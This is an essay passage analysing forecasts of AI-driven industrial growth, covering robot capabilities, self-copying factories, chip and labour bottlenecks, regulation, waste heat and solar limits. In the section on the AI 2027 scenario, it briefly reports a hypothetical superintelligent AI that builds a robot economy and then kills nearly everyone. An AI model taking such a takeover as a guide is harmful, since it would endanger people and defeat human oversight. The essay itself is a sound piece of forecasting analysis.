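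Robots could practice in simulators before there are a million arms, but a reader of Binder's series noted that simulators don't yet reproduce real physics well enough for many manipulation tasks. The reader expected AI to help fix this well before AGI, since the work is mostly programming and physics. A bigger fleet or a better simulator would help less with rare faults, such as a bearing that wears out after five years.

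### Repair without people

Repair is the hardest manual work because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places. An AGI could diagnose the fault, but a robot would still have to reach it and fix it. Binder expects roughly humanoid robots to manage most repairs. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a robot could get the same effect by clamping itself to a heavy wheeled weight. Binder is least sure about work done by feel, such as reaching a connector behind a flange.

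Better design would remove much of this work. Airlines and data centres already replace failed modules and repair them on a bench. New factories could use connectors that a machine can join and parts that line up on pins, as undersea equipment does.

Redesigning equipment for robots would be more useful during fast growth than it is today. After five doublings, at least 97 per cent of the equipment would be new, so old machines built for human hands would hardly matter. But engineers would have to redesign equipment across most of heavy industry, and the first few doublings would come before most of the redesigned equipment existed. Binder also hasn't checked task by task which construction jobs robots could do. He judges the remaining work coarse and heavy enough for machines, which is plausible for pouring concrete but less certain for connecting pipes in a chemical plant.

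### What robots could do in 2026

Robots have been most successful at jobs that consist mainly of moving around. Waymo's robotaxis operate in more than ten US cities and have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, driverless trucks carry ore in mines, and Built Robotics runs autonomous excavators and pile-drivers on building sites. AES's Maximo robot has installed 100 megawatts of solar panels at one site, about 1/7,000 of the solar capacity installed worldwide in 2025.

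Each of these machines does a narrow job under conditions that people have prepared. For example, Waymo has to map every new city and adapt its software. This preparation has kept expansion slow so far, but Binder expects human-level AI to make it unnecessary.

Robots have become better at handling objects faster than some experts expected. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of household tasks that he thought robots could not yet do. Within a few months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots doing most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since published a harder list, which no robot has completed.

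Humanoid robots have demonstrated less. In a Wall Street Journal test, 1X's $20,000 NEO loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle and folded laundry, but a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. The test is good evidence that the robot's body can do these chores, but not that its software can. Humanoids have not demonstrated that they can dig or use power tools. Industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms, though, which suggests that engineers could make humanoids stronger.

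The most useful measurement for an unattended factory would be how many hours a robot works on unfamiliar parts before it needs human help. A video of one successful attempt can't show this. The evidence from 2026 therefore more strongly supports Binder's claim that machines can make the necessary movements than the claim that they could soon do so all day without people.

### From superintelligence to robot factories

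The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build AI, and a vastly superhuman AI exists by mid-2028. Both countries set up special economic zones without the usual regulations. The AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

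In this scenario, the factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The robot economy would double in about a year without outside supplies, and trade with the human economy speeds up its growth. By early 2030 the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI kills nearly everyone that year, and by 2035 it has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan takes 16 to 18 years to launch that much, but it starts with only a square kilometre of solar panels.

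The million robots a month in *AI 2027* comes to 12 million a year, four to eight times the 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by the end of 2030. But *AI 2027* counts robots of all kinds, and drone makers alone already exceed that rate, so the figure is hard to judge without knowing what the robots can do.

*AI 2027* gives two main reasons for its growth rate. First, the United States converted its factories quickly in the Second World War, and the scenario assumes superintelligent planners could do it about five times faster. Second, a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai factory produces about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons.

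The comparison by weight is weak evidence because it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factory, as Davidson and Hadshar's figures do, and because a car is much easier to make than the presses and robots that build it. Binder's calculation from industry accounts includes the factory's suppliers and still gives about a year, so it is better evidence for the same estimate.

*AI 2027* also says it basically agrees with Forethought's account of an industrial explosion, so the two aren't independent support. For later growth, it points to insects and algae, and describes a hypothetical artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. That would require research into a new technology, not just managing existing factories well.

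The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI research and monitor each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in the first scenario. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI that fully automates AI research.

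According to the interview, economic output in Plan A still grows about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, doubling in 13 or 14 months. Countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. AI stays at the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s, so this growth doesn't depend on superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the scenario's countries confine the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor, because otherwise a small difference in growth rates could upset the balance of power. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150 per cent a year while the other grew by 100 per cent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

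*A Short Summary of AI 2040* is very favourable overall, but says the scenario could have explained its robotics forecasts in more detail. This gap is important because automated factories need robots that work without help, and a treaty limiting how fast the factories multiply can't supply those robots.

### Designing a factory and growing one

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a way to make such forecasts easier to check. Researchers would precisely define one technology and state what the AI can do, such as replace any remote worker while running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. They would then estimate how much time or what resources that AI would need to develop the technology.

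One objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates. Epoch AI responds with the example of the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take rockets into space, 41 years before one got there, though it admits that it picked successful examples. Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. But if a billion AIs at the level of top experts could develop something in a few years, smarter ones could presumably develop it at least as quickly, so the estimate is still useful as an upper limit.

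For a self-copying factory, this method separates the time needed to develop the first factory from the time needed to multiply it. Suppose people would need eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for parts and tests to develop the factory. An AI that thought a hundred times faster would cut the eight years to a month, but the two years of waiting would remain. A thousandfold expansion would then take another ten years if the factory doubled every year, but less than six months if it doubled every 16 days. Development would take most of the total time only in the faster case.

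Epoch AI names Binder's solar power system as the only public example it knows of this kind of work. His 16-day figure is the time the finished system would take to double, and it excludes the time AI would need to develop the system. A single outdoor test of whether the plastic film lasts a year would take a year, about twice as long as growing from the solar power of 2025 to a petawatt by doubling every 16 days.

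Development time matters less for the economy with 2017 methods, because most of its factories and machines have already been designed. The main exception is the robots. Binder doesn't estimate how long they would take to develop, but expects engineers and AI to improve them over the several years industry would spend building the first large fleets. That is reasonable if the early robots work well enough to be worth building in large numbers.

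## Which limits would slow the growth first

Even fully autonomous robots would need chips to control them, and chips may run short before steel, land or sunlight does. Most of the limits below would only slow growth or push industry towards a different material, but heat and sunlight would eventually cap growth on Earth.

### Chips and the machines that print them

Chip production has a lot of room to grow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that production could increase about 300,000-fold on Earth (about 18 doublings), and that solar power in space could support a further billionfold increase. The disagreement is about how fast the chip industry could expand.

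A reader told Binder that chips might be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is so complex and has such long lead times that even huge spending might not expand it quickly enough. The shortage might appear only after the fourth doubling.

The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. It delivers a few dozen a year. After ten annual doublings, ASML or its competitors would have to deliver tens of thousands a year, and the specialised suppliers of the machines' mirrors and lasers would have to expand too.

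Binder replied that chips are a small part of all capital and that the industry can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. How much more depends on how long plants take to build. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, broke ground on a plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and began mass production 32 months later. Its first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years.

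If every chip plant took 32 months to build and the industry doubled once a year, it would have more than five plants under construction for each one in operation. If the average lag between spending and opening were half the construction time, the industry would tie up about 2.5 times as much capital as it would with instant construction. An economy could afford that if chip plants were a small part of its capital. But money alone doesn't produce five times as many lithography machines or experienced clean-room builders, so the reader's objection still applies to the first few years.

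Past growth in computing is more encouraging. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites estimates that the total computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. That is slightly faster than the growth needed for an economy to double every year. However, the figure reflects better chips as well as more chips, and Nvidia could grow partly by taking a larger share of existing chip plants' output.

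By early 2026, those chips could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. Working around the clock, they would do the work of about 44 million people. Replacing the whole American workforce of about 160 million would take nearly two more doublings, or 19 months at the recent pace. Replacing the world's 3.5 billion workers would take more than six doublings, or about five years.

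Chips become a bigger problem as growth speeds up. According to figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a typical semiconductor plant has to run for 235 days before it has used as much energy as went into building it, compared with 38 days for an aluminium plant. If the industry doubled once a year, building the plants would add about 45 per cent to the energy needed to make chips. If it doubled every 16 days, as Binder's solar power system could, building the plants would add about ten times the original amount.

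Another reader suggested that the problem might affect only the newest chips, since factories could expand production of older designs much more easily. Older chips would be good enough for most motors and sensors, but AI would need more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. Binder's pessimistic case, in which computing and robot bodies are ten times as expensive, gives a rough idea of the effect on growth. His economy still doubles in 18 months.

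The evidence from chip plants fits a shortage lasting several years better than a permanent limit. It doesn't show that yearly doubling is possible, because no one has doubled the world's advanced chip plants in a year.

### Work that only people can do

Some economists expect a shortage of human work to hold back growth more than any shortage of machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that an economy depends on its "weak links", the essential tasks that are hardest to expand. Their model combines the amounts of all tasks like this:

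**output = (sum of (amount of each task)^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))**

The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. With two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes

**1 / output = 1 / (amount of task A) + 1 / (amount of task B)**

Suppose machines do 100 units of task A and people do 100 units of task B, and output is 50. If the machines did a million units, output would rise to almost 100, but no amount of machine work could raise it above 100.

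Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes substitution even harder. In their scenario, if AI did half of all paid work, worth a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate.

The same model can test Binder's reply that people could still do one task in twenty while output grew twentyfold. The table shows how many times output increases if machines do an unlimited amount of the other nineteen tasks.

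| σ | Amount of human work on the last task stays the same | Everyone moves to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

The middle column uses Jones and Tonetti's formula. The right-hand column follows from Trammell and Korinek's account of a similar model, in which people start by doing every task and move to the remaining tasks as machines take over the others. Binder's twentyfold figure is the lowest in that column, so it is a cautious estimate if workers can switch jobs.

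People might not be able to switch quickly to the last tasks. Most people could help if those tasks were cleaning hospital floors, but if they were aligning the mirrors of a lithography machine, training enough people could take years, and output would at first stay closer to the middle column. Once everyone had moved, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the last tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

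How much growth slows also depends on which tasks remain unautomated. Jones and Tonetti's examples include comforting an elderly patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Binder replies that a shortage of babysitters or doctors doesn't limit how fast factories can build factories. Of these four examples, only the rewiring resembles work that an industrial economy must do, and new factories could use wiring designed for robots to install.

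Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that spreads gradually. If it follows the historical pattern for American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

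These dates are less certain than they look. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure how quickly companies had automated tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, that figure would fall to 0.1 points.

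The larger disagreement is about when the growth would start. Jones and Tonetti ask how soon machines will take over the last tasks, while Binder asks what happens after that. Growth also becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do every task. Their argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that full automation will come early, but only a weak objection to Binder's doubling time.

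### When machines can make machines

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about full automation by a simpler route. If machines can replace people in making more machines, then

**growth rate = share reinvested × machines each machine builds per year − share that wears out**

If each machine could build one new machine a year, and the economy reinvested half its output and lost a tenth of its machines to wear each year, it would grow at 0.4 per year and double in 21 months.

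The machines need to replace people only in making capital goods. If people were still essential for consumer services, those services would improve slowly while the number of machines grew quickly. This supports Binder's reply about babysitters, but it also means that a huge increase in industrial output might raise living standards much less.

Automating research alone would have a smaller lasting effect, because new ideas get harder to find. It would raise long-run growth from about 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, assuming a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find and a population growing by 1 per cent a year. Progress could still speed up at first, and AI researchers might then invent the machines that make full automation possible.

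Land and minerals would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 per cent. If that share stayed at 5 per cent while machines did all the work, then in the long run

**growth of output = growth of technology / 0.05**

If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, growth would be 20 per cent a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. That is slower than Binder's estimate but extremely fast by historical standards. Growth would slow towards that rate only gradually.

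But the 5 per cent share reflects an economy in which land is still fairly plentiful. If industry needed a resource that nothing could replace, that resource would take a rising share of income until growth stopped. Sunlight is the most likely such resource, although Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

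### Permits, land and buyers

Governments could slow growth long before sunlight ran short, but Binder doubts they could stop it. If one American state kept out the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States held back, China might not, and even if both agreed to hold back, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines. If countries start with equal output and double it every year, one that starts two years early has four times the output of each of the others.

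This is a strong argument against relying on a ban by one country. It is weaker against an agreement among a few countries that control something every automated economy needs. Advanced chips are an obvious choice, because few companies can make them or the machines that print them. The scarcity that slows growth in the early years would also make restraint easier to enforce. Governments can also act quickly on AI itself. Binder notes that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, though export controls hold back a country's rivals, not its own industry.

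Waiting for an ordinary permit doesn't tie up steel or machinery, so companies can apply years before they need the extra capacity, as they can with mines. According to Forethought, Binder expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

A refusal slows growth more than a delay does, and refusals could become more common as industry spread. Supplying the world's present energy use with Binder's solar power system would take an area about the size of Texas. Each later doubling would take as much new land as the system already covered, and much of it would belong to people who might not want to sell.

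Deserts could postpone that conflict. The Sahara alone could supply about twelve times the energy the world uses now, so the first three or four doublings would need only a few willing governments. But permits and grid connections are already among the main obstacles to solar power in many countries, and their governments have so far accepted the slower growth.

Growth also requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so ordinary demand could absorb more than three doublings. An economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, by Binder's estimate, and would reach tenfold production in about five and a half years. After ten doublings, less than 17 years from the start, people would have to want about a thousand times as much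 as they have now.

Critics argue that factories built only to make more factories would end in overproduction and falling profits. The idle capacity and losses of solar panel makers support this argument, since the world could have used far more power but there were too few buyers even at low prices.

In Trammell and Korinek's model, savers earn very high returns when machines copy themselves quickly, and under most assumptions about how people value the future, saving doesn't fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth. But a model of savers can't predict what governments and the owners of automated factories would want. Military competition might keep them building for decades, but without it they might stop after a few doublings because they had enough.

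### Heat and sunlight on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, study how exponential growth in energy use would warm an Earth-like planet, and treat the warming as a threat to life there. This warming would continue even if industry stopped emitting carbon dioxide.

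The Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight. Adding 1 per cent, or 1.2 petawatts, and spreading it over the planet's 510 million square kilometres gives

**1.2 × 10^15 watts / 5.1 × 10^14 square metres = 2.4 watts per square metre**

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and is expected to warm the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, 1.2 petawatts of it would cause nearly 2 °C of warming, on top of any warming from greenhouse gases.

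World energy use is now about 19 terawatts, and six doublings would raise it to about 1,200 terawatts. At 1 per cent growth a year, that would take more than 400 years, which is why waste heat rarely comes up in climate policy. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in six years. Two years later, it would be adding more than 9 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, enough for about 7 °C of warming. A mistake about how much heat is tolerable would therefore make little difference to when waste heat limits growth.

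The limit applies in full to nuclear fission and fusion because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in matter. A typical nuclear plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, so plants producing 1.2 petawatts of heat would generate about 0.4 petawatts of electricity. That much electricity is between four and five doublings from today's total energy use.

Solar panels are different because the sunlight they catch was already reaching the Earth. Most of it would have warmed the ground. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a factory instead. The planet warms only if the panel absorbs light that the ground would have reflected:

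**added heat = sunlight × (share the ground reflects − share the panel reflects)**

Panels absorb only slightly more sunlight than dark soil or forest. At sea they would add almost nothing to the sunlight absorbed, because water reflects even less than most panels. The increase is much larger in bright deserts. If sand reflects 35 per cent of sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, each square metre at a site with 200 watts of sunlight absorbs an extra 50 watts. Binder's film generates only 40 watts from the same area.

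The 38 million square kilometres of film needed to deliver a petawatt would add about 1.9 petawatts of heat if all of it covered bright sand, more than the 1 per cent considered above. Real sites would be darker on average, and engineers could offset some of the heat by brightening other surfaces or designing panels to reflect the infrared light they can't use. But panels would warm the planet most in the sunny, empty deserts that are otherwise best suited to solar power.

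Solar collectors in orbit would avoid using land, but beaming their power down would still heat the Earth. They catch sunlight that would have missed the planet, so all the power they send down becomes added heat, including whatever the receivers waste. Using the power in orbit avoids this, because satellites radiate their heat straight into space. Once industry on Earth neared its heat limit, there would be a strong reason to put new data centres and factories in space, even if they cost more there.

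Without power from space, the sunlight reaching Earth sets the final limit on growth. About 174 petawatts reach the top of the atmosphere, and clouds, air and low sun angles cut the useful part to roughly a quarter. The best laboratory cells convert 39 per cent of ordinary sunlight and 47 per cent of concentrated sunlight. At those efficiencies, panels covering the whole Earth could supply 17 to 20 petawatts, which is about a thousand times what people use now, or ten doublings.

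Reaching that ceiling would leave no open land or sea, so nobody would want to do it. Floating panels today work mainly on calm water, although some have survived strong winds and waves. Binder's design for land alone would deliver about 4 petawatts, fewer than eight doublings from today. At one doubling a year, even the higher figure would postpone the end of growth on Earth by little more than two years.

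### The limits in order of scale

For each limit, the table shows the number of doublings from today's level of the quantity affected, such as world energy use or the number of robots made each year. It leaves out construction delays, energy payback times and consumption, which affect the pace at every scale.

| Limit | Scale at which it binds | Doublings from today | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and bans | Any | – | Slow growth, or stop it if nearly every country agrees |
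| Advanced chips | When demand exceeds the plants already being built | 0–4 | Slow growth for several years |
| Oil | Economy two to four times as large | 1–2 | Calls for a substitute |
| Caesium and iodine in thin solar panels | 60–70 terawatts | Nearly 2 | Calls for a caesium substitute and iodine from seawater |
| Silver in solar cells | Six times the cells made in 2024 | 2.5 | Calls for a substitute, probably copper |
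| Consumer demand | More than ten times today's output | Over 3 | Slows growth unless owners or governments want more factories |
| People still doing one task in twenty | At least 20 times today's output, if workers can switch | 4.3 or more | Slows growth to the pace at which people improve |
| Gearboxes for humanoid robots | 500,000 robots a year | 5 | Slows growth until new plants open |
| Heat from nuclear or beamed power | 1.2 petawatts of heat | 6 | Stops growth of these sources on Earth |
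| Solar panels on all land | 4 petawatts delivered | Nearly 8 | Stops growth on land |
| Solar panels on land and sea | 17–20 petawatts | 10 | Stops growth on Earth |
| Rocket launches from Earth | About 10 million tonnes a year | 12 | Calls for factories on the Moon |
| Heat on Mercury | A swarm supplying 5 × 10^20 watts | About 25 | Slows growth unless the collectors are very thin |
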